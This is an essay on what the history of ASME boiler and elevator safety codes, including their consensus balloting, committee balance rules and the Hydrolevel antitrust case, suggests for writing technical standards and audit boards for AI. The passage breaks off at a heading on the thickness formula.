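# What Elevator and Boiler Safety Codes Teach About Writing Technical Standards for AI

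## Where the boiler and elevator codes came from

Volunteer committees of engineers, manufacturers, insurers, users and public officials write the technical rules that most boilers, pressure vessels and elevators in the United States and Canada must meet. The committees work for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society founded in 1880. Governments then adopt the rules as law, and inspectors check the machines against them. The Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code (the boiler code), which ASME first published in 1915, covers vessels that hold steam, gas or hot liquid under pressure. The elevator code, ASME A17.1, dates from 1921, and ASME now issues it jointly with the Canadian elevator code, CSA B44.

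The boiler and elevator codes are both consensus standards, which are technical documents approved by a committee of affected interests under rules that require it to hear and answer objections. Approval need not be unanimous, so the committee can answer an objection and still outvote the objector. A safety code is a consensus standard written as enforceable rules so that a government can adopt it as law. The state, province or city that adopts and enforces the code is called the jurisdiction, or, among engineers, the "authority having jurisdiction".

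Steam power had been killing people for most of a century before anyone in America tried this arrangement. Congress tried other things first.

### How the machines kill

A boiler heats water in a closed metal shell. Under pressure, the water stays liquid well above 212°F, its boiling point in an open pan. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and part of the water flashes into steam, which takes up more than a thousand times as much space. Most of the explosion's force comes from the hot water, so even a small vessel is dangerous. The National Board, the North American body of boiler inspectors, calculates that the water in a 30-gallon hot-water tank at 90 pounds per square inch would release about 314,000 foot-pounds of energy as it flashed into steam, enough to lift a 3,000-pound car about a hundred feet.

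A cylindrical boiler shell tends to split lengthwise, largely because of its shape. Steam at pressure *p* in a cylinder of diameter *D* pushes the two halves of the shell apart with a force of *pD* on every inch of length, and two thicknesses of plate, 2*t*, hold them together. The stress in the plate is therefore *pD*/2*t*, twice the stress caused by steam pushing on the ends. Nineteenth-century boilermakers commonly rolled a plate into a tube, overlapped its edges and riveted them, which left a lengthwise seam to bear this larger stress. The rivet holes weaken this lap joint by removing metal, and the overlap keeps the shell from being truly round, so the plate bends a little at the joint whenever the pressure rises. After years of bending, a crack can start where the two plates touch and nobody can see it. In 1897 *American Machinist* described such a crack in a piece of plate from a working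 boiler that had been thought sound.

The obvious danger with an elevator is that its rope will break or come loose and the car will fall. At the New York Crystal Palace in 1854, Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety device with hinged catches that engaged toothed racks beside the platform and held it when the rope let go. *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes failures of the device. In February 1861, workers at a New York factory replaced the rope on an Otis elevator and did not secure it properly. The loaded car dropped from the fifth floor, the catches did not engage until the second, and the shock killed an employee. Otis found that the car's frame had become distorted and blocked the spring. He added that he had "never warranted elevators to be perfectly safe", since he could not control how people used them. A month later,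 one of the factory's owners slipped while reaching for the control rope and fell down the open shaft.

That second death was the more typical kind. Most elevator deaths involved the doorway, although the public worried about the cables. *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, by US Bureau of Standards engineers Oakes and Dickinson (1921), reports 721 elevator deaths in Manhattan coroners' records from 1907 to 1918. In 292 of them, somebody fell down the shaft. In 335, a moving car crushed somebody against the sill or the door frame. All other causes, including broken cables and falling cars, accounted for the remaining 94. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, falling elevators caused 24 of 401 elevator deaths.

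The people exposed to these dangers could not judge them. A passenger leaning on a closed shaft door cannot tell whether the latch has caught, and when the Bureau's engineers examined several hundred ordinary latches, they found 30 per cent out of order. A factory owner could inspect a boiler inside and out and still miss a crack between two plates. The passengers and factory workers also had not chosen the equipment and had no say in how hard its owner ran it.

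### Congress and the steamboats

Congress first took up boiler explosions because of steamboats, whose owners competed on speed and ran their boilers at higher pressure to go faster. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the speed record from Cincinnati to St. Louis, exploded together just after the boat left a Cincinnati landing. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act that July.

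The Act of 1838 required steamboat owners to get a licence from an inspector whom the local federal judge appointed. The inspector had to check that the hull was sound and the engine and boilers were safe, and the boat had to carry "suitable" lifeboats. Congress defined none of these terms, so each inspector decided alone what counted as safe. The judges knew little about steam, and the Act rightly barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which excluded many of the people who understood it. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was carrying about 500 passengers on the Hudson. It had two lifeboats, which an inspector must have thought suitable, since the boat evidently had its licence. It caught fire after racing a rival, and at least seventy people died.

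Congress responded thirty-three days later with a very different law. The Act of 1852 listed the materials builders could use for boilers and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure to see whether the shell holds. Cold water stores little energy, so a shell that fails the test leaks or splits instead of exploding. The Act also set out how to check safety valves and fusible plugs, fixed the numbers of lifeboats and life preservers, and required pilots and engineers to pass an examination. It still left inspections to local officials and did not prohibit racing itself.

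Thirteen years later the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis while carrying well over 2,000 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that more than 1,500 died and that the cause was never determined; later historians count over 1,700 dead and point to a hasty patch on a boiler that needed fuller repair. If they are right, the written rules were adequate but poorly enforced. The Act of 1871 addressed enforcement by creating a national Steamboat Inspection Service whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications. It also extended licensing to captains and mates and let inspectors cap the number of passengers. The US Coast Guard does the service's work today.

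Steamboat regulation took thirty-three years to get from a vague duty, through detailed rules with uneven enforcement, to a single competent inspectorate. That history suggests that a duty to be safe achieves little until someone defines in writing what it requires. In 2024, California came close to starting with a similarly vague duty for AI. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down completely, but it left much of the technical detail to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

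But specific rules are hard to write for AI. Congress could require a hydrostatic test in 1852 because engineers already had one, whereas nobody has an equivalent test for a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do so many kinds of task that its maker cannot list its uses in advance. Specific rules also become outdated. The precise part of Senate Bill 1047 was its threshold, which a model met if it cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing gets cheaper every year, so models of that size would soon have fallen below the dollar figure and out of the law, and the bill gave the agency no power to lower that figure. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 had a similar problem. Parliament had twelve-ton traction engines in mind when it set a limit of four miles an hour and required a man with a red flag to walk in front, but one-ton motor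 cars had to obey the same speed limit until 1896.

### Brockton

The Steamboat Acts did not cover boilers on land. Regulating those was left to the states, which had made few rules.

R. B. Grover & Company made shoes in a four-storey wooden factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It kept an older boiler as a spare, and on Sunday, March 19, 1905, the engineer fired it up so that the main boiler could be shut down. A little before eight the next morning, the older boiler exploded. The seam along its rear section gave way, and most of the boiler, with its tubes, flew 211 feet. One wing of the factory collapsed at once with about 200 people inside. Gas jets set the wreckage alight, naphtha and oily floors fed the fire, and the sprinklers were useless because the collapse had broken their pipes. Many people who survived the collapse burned to death before rescuers could reach them. The fullest early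 account is The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905).

Sources agree that 58 people died but differ on the date of the explosion. ASME's *145 Years and Counting* and other ASME pages give March 10, which looks like an error that ASME has repeated. *The Locomotive*, published the following month, dates the explosion to Monday, March 20, and March 10 was a Friday. The injury counts differ because they cover different groups. *The Locomotive* gives 117, but only for people in the part that collapsed. A 2005 issue of the *National Board Bulletin*, headed *South Carolina Boiler Safety Act*, gives 150 for the disaster as a whole.

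Brockton is important because the safeguards of the day had all been in place. The boiler had passed a hydrostatic test at 150 pounds per square inch when new in 1891. An insurance company had inspected it ever since, most recently on December 28, 1904, when its inspector found no defects. Massachusetts law required a fusible plug, a stopper of soft metal that melts and lets the steam out if the water drops too low. This boiler had one, and investigators found it unmelted, which shows that there was enough water. This also counts against the National Board Bulletin's statement that the boiler overheated. The cause appears to have been a crack in the lap joint that did not leak because it had not yet gone through the plate.

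The Locomotive, which called such a crack undetectable, was the magazine of the Hartford Steam Boiler company. The company's inspector had passed the boiler, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But two state inspectors and three from insurance companies also told the inquest that lap-joint boilers were liable to these cracks and that no known test would find them. The district attorney brought no charges. He said that if anyone was morally responsible, it was the man who devised this type of boiler.

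When inspection cannot find a defect, better inspection will not prevent the resulting accident, so the rules have to extend to how the equipment is designed and built.

### From a state board to a national boiler code

A second shoe-factory boiler exploded in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906, and the governor demanded action in his inaugural address. The state passed a boiler law and set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The histories also disagree about when the law passed and who set up the board. One ASME page dates the law to 1909, which cannot be right if the board it created published its rules in 1908. A date of 1907 fits better with the two years of legislative work that the National Board Bulletin describes. The True Harnessing of Steam credits ASME with assembling the board, while the society's other account credits the state. The state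 probably founded it, since the board had legal powers.

The Massachusetts rules were short and specific. For example, they limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for plugs and rivets. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, so a manufacturer who sold in both states had two sets of rules to satisfy and the prospect of dozens more. According to the magazine Invention & Technology, Edward D. Meier, who was president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a national boiler code that same year. The growing number of rules presumably helps explain why the proposal came from someone in the business. John A. Stevens, who chaired the committee, had sat on the Massachusetts board.

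ASME had already issued a boiler standard, its first, in 1884. It covered how to run a trial of a steam boiler, so that two people who measured the same boiler would get comparable results, but not how to build one. The new committee, which began work nearly thirty years later, had a wider task. *Pressure vessel safety*, a history of the code from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes it as standard specifications for the construction of boilers and other pressure vessels and for their care in service.

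Many people in the trade opposed such an agreement. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted inspection requirements different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. This account comes from ASME, the target of his criticism, so Parker's reasons may have been better than they sound. He was right that the code could lead to state control. ASME could not make anyone follow its code, but it was writing the code in a form that states could enact, and a state that did so would control boiler design.

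The committee finished the first edition in 1914, and ASME published it in 1915 as *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*. ASME describes it as a single book of 114 pages, each five by eight inches.

### The elevator code

Elevator codes went through the same stages faster, and without a disaster like the one in Brockton. The pressure came from taller buildings and a muddle of local rules. San Francisco, Boston and New York all introduced elevator regulations between 1911 and 1914. ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* describes these local codes as inconsistent with one another and based mainly on field experience, anecdote and accident reports. California went further than most. Elevator World's *California's Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918* recounts that a state commission published tentative standards in 1916,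 held public hearings, issued official orders that October, and revised them through another round of hearings before a second edition in April 1918.

Rules for elevator doors differed widely from place to place. Philadelphia required an interlock on passenger elevators, a device that keeps the car from moving until the shaft door is locked and keeps the door locked when the car is elsewhere. The rest of Pennsylvania required an interlock and, on electric elevators, a contact on the car door. New York City did not require an interlock, so a manufacturer could legally sell a passenger elevator there that would be illegal in Philadelphia, ninety miles away.

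A national elevator code appeared in 1917, but sources disagree about who produced it. The historian Gray, in Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1*, attributes it to the Elevator Manufacturers Association. ASME's *Heavy Lifting* also says the manufacturers wrote first and ASME took over after the war. Oakes and Dickinson, who worked on the revision, state that an ASME subcommittee prepared the 1917 code and ASME published it. The manufacturers may have drafted the code that ASME then published. Either way, ASME began rewriting it within months. The Bureau of Standards, which had meanwhile produced elevator rules for navy yards and explosives plants, joined the work in 1918 and gave up the idea of a separate code the next year.

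The committee argued most about doors, so the Bureau's engineers examined thousands of landings in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York. In Philadelphia, every landing had an interlock, as the law required, but 13 per cent of the interlocks did not work, nearly half of them in one group of buildings that the city inspector seemed to have overlooked. In the big office buildings of downtown New York, where no law applied, owners had fitted interlocks or contacts at more than a third of the landings, and only two of 1,926 such landings had defective devices. Good maintenance evidently mattered at least as much as a legal requirement.

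Oakes and Dickinson also studied the emergency switch, which lets an operator run the car with the door protection off. On 43 elevators in uptown New York, somebody had left the switch on for no mechanical reason at 29 per cent of the landings. They therefore proposed a switch that works only while the operator holds it. They wrote their proposals as code requirements, which by their account agreed in all essentials with what the ASME committee had tentatively adopted.

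Their best evidence for compulsory interlocks came from Philadelphia, where 23 people died in elevator accidents in 1918. Four of them died on passenger elevators, and only one of the four was a passenger. Most of the rest died on freight elevators, for which the city required no interlocks. The comparison is rough, since freight elevators differ in other ways and nobody had counted the trips each kind made, but it was still much more evidence than Congress had when it passed the 1838 Act.

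ASME issued the finished code in 1921, with help from manufacturers, insurers, architects and government engineers. The code covered dumbwaiters and escalators as well as elevators, and its 25 pages included rules on switches, door locks and speed. It got the name A17 with its second edition, in 1925.

### Who writes standards for AI

A technical standard for AI is the same kind of document. It may define vocabulary, describe how to test a model, or set requirements for the model or the organisation that makes it. Internationally, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does most of this work, and its members are national standards bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes and does not set a level of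 performance for the product. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act, at the European Commission's request. In the United States, the main government agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance and contains no requirements that an inspector could enforce. NIST was formerly called the Bureau of Standards, which sent engineers out to test the latches on elevator doors.

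## How a code committee decides

A change to the boiler code starts with a few volunteers and must pass several larger groups before ASME publishes it. Nearly 1,000 volunteers keep the code up to date, according to ACHR News' *ASME BPV Code Set to Incorporate 42 Changes in 2019*. Steve Rossi, an ASME committee secretary, says in the article that everything starts in task groups and moves up through subcommittees to a standards committee of 30 to 40 members, with an ASME board above that.

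An example makes the steps easier to follow. A low-water cutoff is a switch that turns off a boiler's burner when the water runs low. Water in a working boiler bobs up and down, so the switch can trip while there is still plenty left. Suppose an engineer asks ASME for a rule that lets the cutoff wait a few seconds before it acts. (The example is not entirely invented. A quarrel over such a delay reached the US Supreme Court in 1982.)

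### From request to ballot

ASME gives each proposal to a project team. Under ASME's (2015) operating procedures for code committees, the team normally has an ASME staff member to run the project and a committee member who knows the subject. It can also include outsiders, including the person who asked for the change. The team drafts the rule and should let the people the rule affects comment on the drafts. The team can then call a vote, as can a committee officer, the supervisory board, a majority at a meeting, or any five participants who sign a petition, so a chairman who dislikes the cutoff proposal cannot keep it from a vote by himself.

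The first ballot stays open for four to six weeks, according to ASME's *B5 Consensus Process for Standards Development* (2024), a training module for volunteers. A member can approve the proposal, disapprove of it, or abstain for lack of expertise or time to study it. A member with a conflict of interest marks the ballot "not voting". The proposal passes at this stage only if at least two-thirds approve, the approvals come from more than half of the whole committee, and nobody disapproves.

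A single reasoned objection is therefore enough to delay the rule. The objector should propose a change that would resolve it, and the project team must respond to every comment relevant to the proposal. If the team changes the technical content, the committee must vote again.

In the second ballot, which ASME calls a recirculation, members see the objections and the team's answers and may change their votes. They may raise a new objection only to support an earlier one or to oppose a change in the text. This stops anyone from holding back an objection until the last moment. The rule now passes with a two-thirds vote, even if some members still object, again provided that more than half of the whole committee approves.

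The two-thirds is a share of the committee's membership, not of the votes cast. ASME's 2015 procedures subtract only the members who mark "not voting" and those who disapprove without giving relevant reasons. Abstentions and missing ballots stay in the total and so work against the proposal. Here is how a committee of 30 might vote on the cutoff rule:

| Response | First ballot | Second ballot | In the total? |
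|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | 21 | Yes |
| Disapproved, with reasons | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Abstained | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Returned no ballot | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Disapproved, no reasons | 1 | 1 | No |
| Not voting (conflict of interest) | 2 | 2 | No |

Three of the 30 drop out, which leaves 27, so the rule needs 18 approvals, or two-thirds. In the first ballot, 20 members approve, which would be enough if nobody had objected. But four members object, so the team answers them and shortens the permitted delay from ten seconds to five. Two of the four then approve. One member who approved of ten seconds thinks five is useless and switches to disapproval, which the procedure allows because the text has changed. The rule passes with 21 votes, and ASME must tell the three remaining objectors that they can appeal. The 2024 module does not specify how to treat missing ballots, but excluding the one in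 this example would lower the total to 26, and the committee would still need 18 approvals.

The requirement that more than half of the whole committee approve matters when many members have conflicts of interest. If ten of the 30 members stood aside, 14 approvals would reach two-thirds of the remaining 20, but 16 would still be required.

### Public review, boards and appeals

Anyone can comment on the cutoff rule during a public review, which ASME announces on its website and in *Standards Action*, the bulletin of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI is the private body that accredits organisations to write American National Standards. The comment period depends on how easily people can get the text. APPA, an association for people who run school and university buildings, follows the same ANSI rules for its own standards. Its *Accredited Procedures for the Development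 of American National Standards* (2016) allows 30 days if ANSI can print the whole revision in its bulletin, 45 if readers can get an electronic copy within a day of asking, and 60 otherwise. The project team must respond to outsiders too, and any of the outsiders' objections that remain unresolved go back to the committee, whose members may change their votes.

The supervisory board then checks that the committee followed its procedures. It does not normally reopen the technical argument, although a board member who believes the rule endangers the public can raise that concern. ANSI receives the committee's roster and a record of how each member voted. It too considers technical issues only to see whether objectors got a fair hearing. If nobody has an unresolved objection, both bodies can approve the rule without a formal vote. ASME must publish an American National Standard within six months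 of ANSI's approval.

These waiting periods are fairly short. Public review can run during the ballot, so a rule that nobody opposes could complete both in little more than a month. A technical change to the proposed rule requires another ballot, normally of at least two weeks, and another public review of at least 30 days. ASME publishes a new edition of the boiler code every two years, and volunteers presumably spend most of that time drafting and arguing around their regular jobs. An AI standards committee could follow the same procedure on a shorter cycle.

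Appeals take longer. An objector has 20 working days to give notice, which stops the rule from going ahead, and ten more to pay a fee and file a statement of up to 30 double-spaced pages. The committee must then give at least 20 working days' notice of a hearing. If everyone uses the time allowed, the hearing can be ten weeks away.

ASME's *B7. The Appeals Process* (2024) sets out three levels of appeal within the society. The committee that passed the rule hears the appeal first, either as a whole or through a panel of its members. The supervisory board hears the next appeal, and it can overrule the committee on how it ran the process but must send technical questions back to it. The third level, the Board on Hearings and Appeals, considers only whether the objector got due process. The objector can then appeal to ANSI, again only about procedure. An engineer who thinks five seconds is too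 long therefore always has to argue the engineering before the committee that outvoted them. This keeps technical decisions with people who understand boilers, but it offers little help if most of them are wrong.

Anyone may also appeal a committee's failure to act, at any time. That right matters because inaction can be dangerous too, as it was when children died in the gap between the doors of home elevators.

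### Who may sit on a committee

Counting votes fairly achieves little if one industry fills the seats. ASME sorts committee members into interest categories, such as manufacturers, installers, designers, owners, regulators, insurers and inspectors, and a general-interest group. Members vote as individuals rather than for their employers, but ASME classifies them by the business interests of whoever supports their committee work. A consultant paid by a boiler manufacturer to serve on a committee should therefore count as a manufacturer.

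On an ASME committee that writes safety codes, no category of members may hold more than a third of the seats unless the other categories and the supervisory board agree. For other product standards, the limit is half. These limits match what ANSI calls its "historical" criteria for balance, which APPA also adopts, though ANSI can approve a different formula. When a committee falls short of balance, APPA's mild remedy is to recruit from the missing groups.

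Under the one-third limit and the two-thirds vote, one industry cannot write the code alone, but it comes very close to being able to block a change. On a committee of 30, the largest category can hold ten seats. If all ten vote against a rule and the other 20 vote for it, the rule passes with exactly two-thirds. If just one of those 20 votes against it, abstains or forgets to vote, the rule fails. This near-veto is a serious weakness in safety work, because the change is often a stricter rule and the old rule stays in force when the vote fails.

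The limit also depends on how the committee defines the interest categories, which ASME lets it propose, subject to the board's approval. Large elevator companies commonly design, make and install their equipment. If designers, manufacturers and installers count as separate interests and each holds a third of the seats, people from the elevator industry could fill the whole committee without breaking the rule.

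The elevator industry's share of the early elevator code committees fell between 1921 and 1925. In Elevator World, Gray counts 55 people whose help ASME acknowledged in the 1921 code, of whom 24, or 44 per cent, came from the industry. Gray gives the share as 37 per cent, probably because he includes the ASME committee in charge of the work, which had no industry members. The 1925 committee had 37 members, of whom nine, or 24 per cent, came from the industry. The number of elevator companies involved fell from 15 to six.

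The two groups are not directly comparable, since many of the people ASME thanked in 1921 were advisers, whereas the 1925 figures describe a formal committee. Industry's smaller share also did not necessarily mean it had less influence. Seven of the nine industry members had worked on the 1921 code, and all nine served again on the committee for the 1931 edition, which had only three new members. People who stay that long know the reasons for each rule, and newcomers have to rely on them for that knowledge.

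### *ASME v. Hydrolevel*

The best-known abuse of the boiler code involved an interpretation rather than a vote on a rule. An interpretation is a committee's official answer to a question about what an existing rule means.

The code's section on heating boilers required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and early in 1971 the company won over an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

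John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, the publisher of *The Locomotive*. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code, and another McDonnell & Miller vice-president signed it. As was routine, ASME's staff secretary forwarded the letter to Hardin as subcommittee chairman. ASME's procedures let a chairman answer without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as unofficial, and Hardin answered the letter himself.

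The reply went out in April 1971 on ASME's letterhead with the secretary's signature. It warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed to meet the code. Since most states had made the code law, few buyers would want to risk installing the device.

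Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a customer months later and complained. ASME referred the complaint to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. James stayed out of the discussion but helped word the answer, which confirmed the first letter but added that the code did not prohibit time delays. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. James's part in the original letter became public only at a Senate hearing in 1975. Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws, and McDonnell & Miller and Hartford Steam Boiler settled. ASME fought the case and lost before a jury and a court of appeals.

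ASME argued in the Supreme Court that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The Court ruled against it by six votes to three in May 1982. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion held that an organisation is liable under antitrust law when its agents act with its apparent authority, even if they act only to benefit themselves. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and ASME was in the best position to prevent its volunteers from misusing its name. Quoting an earlier case, Blackmun called ASME "in reality an extragovernmental agency". Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, thought it unfair to make a non-profit society pay triple damages for a scheme it had not authorised or profited from, and feared that such liability would discourage useful work. Congress partly addressed that concern in a 2004 law that limits standards bodies to single damages if they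 notify the government of their activities in advance, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

ASME's procedures for interpretations are now much stricter. Under the 2015 rules, an interpretation needs either a vote of the full committee or subcommittee in which two-thirds raise no objection, or the unanimous agreement of a special committee of at least five people, one of them from ASME's staff. No interest category may have a majority on the special committee or the subcommittee. An interpretation may not add to or change the code, or endorse or rate a product, and ASME must publish it. Volunteers can still give informal opinions, but they must label them as informal and may not use the letterhead that ASME reserves for interpretations.

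These rules would have made the 1971 letter much harder to produce, since Hardin would have needed at least four other people to agree. But they do not require the person who sends a question to disclose who helped draft it. The limits on interest categories would not have separated the two men either, because James worked for a manufacturer and Hardin for an insurer. Balanced membership protects against known interests, but publication is probably better protection against a private arrangement between members of different categories, because it lets the competitor who stands to lose see the ruling in time to fight it.

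### The European committee for AI

The main committee writing AI standards with legal force is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. It drafts harmonised standards for the AI Act. These are European standards that the Commission requests. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. JTC 21's experts write the drafts, but the national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry and vote on them, whereas an ASME committee's members make the final decision themselves.

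These experts are hard to identify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21 or whose interests they represented. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group believed that big technology companies prevailed. In February 2026 the European Commission replied that it had no official figures. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

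The Commission's one piece of evidence was a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half. This is weak evidence that the committee is balanced, because the Commission did not report how many experts responded, and "independents" may include consultants with clients in the industry. The complainant wanted consultants to name their clients for this reason, and ASME would ask who pays for them to attend.

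The Commission could say more about the organisations that EU law recognises as representing wider interests. Four take part, one each for small businesses, consumers, trade unions and the environment, and all get EU funding. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the environmental group mostly watches. Seven Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.

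The Commission changed its account of its role during the dispute. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them (European Commission, 2025). A year later it accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. The Ombudsman had pressed it on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 the same court ruled that the public has a right to see such standards once they are finished. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court did not say whether this right extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintains that the right does not extend to them,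 because a draft has no legal effect.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission was holding the standards bodies to account, reviewing the substance of their work and trying to involve more of civil society. But she asked it to use the means it has to encourage those bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

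The Commission had rejected the complainant's main proposal, which was to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. This is a fair objection to that rule, but ASME's practice avoids the problem. An ASME committee admits manufacturers, records them as manufacturers, limits their share of the seats and expects them to stand aside when they have a conflict. ASME's meetings are also open to the public, apart from sessions on matters such as personnel and litigation, and APPA lists the members of its working groups on its website. JTC 21 could publish its experts' affiliations without excluding engineers from industry.

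### Questions of value

Members of a boiler committee may disagree over a time delay, but they all want to prevent the boiler from exploding. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, object in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that standards for AI settle questions of value on which nobody should expect consensus. For example, if a program that screens job applicants is adjusted to wrongly reject fewer qualified people from one group, it may wrongly reject more qualified people from another. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they can't determine by measurement which applicants should bear the errors. In its exchange with the Commission, Corporate Europe Observatory similarly pointed out that harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety, and that those for the AI Act are the first to address fundamental rights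 explicitly.

The ASME record weakens this objection somewhat. Boiler and elevator committees have always made value judgments. Setting the safety margin for a boiler shell partly means deciding how much money a life is worth. Whether Philadelphia should have made building owners pay for interlocks on freight elevators was also partly a question of values. ASME's procedure does not require everyone to agree, since a proposal can pass even if a third of the committee opposes it.

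But the last point also counts in Hadfield and Clark's favour. People generally accept losing a vote on values in a legislature they helped to elect, but they have much less reason to accept the decision of 30 experts they did not choose. ASME's codes partly avoid this problem because they bind nobody until a jurisdiction adopts them, and the jurisdiction can amend them first. That works when legislators can understand what they are adopting, but they could easily miss a value judgment inside a test procedure for an AI model.

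AI standards would benefit from separating how to measure something from how much of it to allow. ASME's 1884 standard for boiler trials covered only measurement, and ASME did not publish pressure limits for another thirty years. A committee of AI experts could reasonably decide how to test whether a model helps people make weapons, or how to count a hiring program's errors. An elected government could then decide what result is acceptable. Choosing which errors to count is still partly a value judgment, but this division leaves the committee with the questions where expertise helps most.

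Hadfield and Clark propose a different division of labour, which they call regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw the licence of any that failed. A regulator could attract customers by being lenient, so the plan depends on how well the government checks.

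Hydrolevel gives some reason for concern about regulators that companies can hire and dismiss. ASME did not depend on McDonnell & Miller for its income, yet two volunteers still used ASME's name against a competitor. A regulator that did depend on the companies it oversaw would be under more pressure. The government would also need outcomes that it can count. Coroners could count deaths in elevator shafts, and an elevator regulator that let the number rise would soon have had to explain it. An AI regulator's results on hiring programs or fraud would show up in a similar way. But a careless regulator and a careful one might both report no catastrophes for years, and the government could not tell them apart until it was too late. For that kind of risk, somebody has to judge the methods themselves, which is what a code committee does.

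However, competition would have one advantage over ASME. A company that thinks a boiler committee is slow or wrong can appeal, but the same committee hears appeals on engineering questions. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the company could go to another regulator.

### A permanent board for audit standards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues are more worried that standards will go out of date. They argue that writing standards for AI audits is insufficient, and harmful if it produces many inconsistent standards that people ignore and that the technology soon overtakes. They want a permanent board to develop and keep revising auditing methods, and auditors to examine how a company develops a model as well as the finished product. They draw on accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals.

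The history of the boiler code supports the main part of this argument. States had begun to write separate rulebooks before ASME issued its first code, and that code would be useless today if the committee had disbanded. ASME and ANSI also have rules to prevent neglect. A committee has to revise or reaffirm a standard within five years or ask for an extension, and a standard that goes ten years without being revised or reaffirmed stops being an American National Standard. ANSI lets developers review some mature standards only once every ten years, but not standards that concern safety or health.

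Even so, a new edition every two years would be too slow for AI models, which change within months. A board could shorten the ballots, but it would probably depend more on quick rulings between editions. ASME's include Code Cases, which permit new materials and methods, and interpretations, which a special committee can approve in about two weeks. These rulings are also the easiest part of the system to abuse, because few people take part and hardly anyone outside is watching. An AI audit board that issued dozens a year would need, from its first day, the protections that ASME adopted for interpretations. If the board were a private American body, *Hydrolevel* would give it a financial reason to enforce them.

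Filling the seats would be harder. If no interest could hold more than a third of them, at least two-thirds would have to go to people from outside the AI developers. A boiler committee can easily find outsiders with the right knowledge, since insurers and state inspectors examine the insides of boilers for a living and often know more about how they fail than the manufacturers do. JTC 21's consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses know a good deal about how AI affects people, but few of them have been able to examine the most advanced models from the inside. Unless many more outsiders get that access, an AI audit board could meet the one-third limit and still have to rely on the developers for most of its information.

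## What a code requirement contains

The boiler code gives a formula for a pressure vessel's required wall thickness and specifies the source of most of its inputs. An inspector who doubts that a wall is thick enough can measure it and repeat the designer's calculation, and two people who disagree about the answer can usually find out who made the mistake. AI standards contain very little that anyone can check this way.

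### The thickness formula

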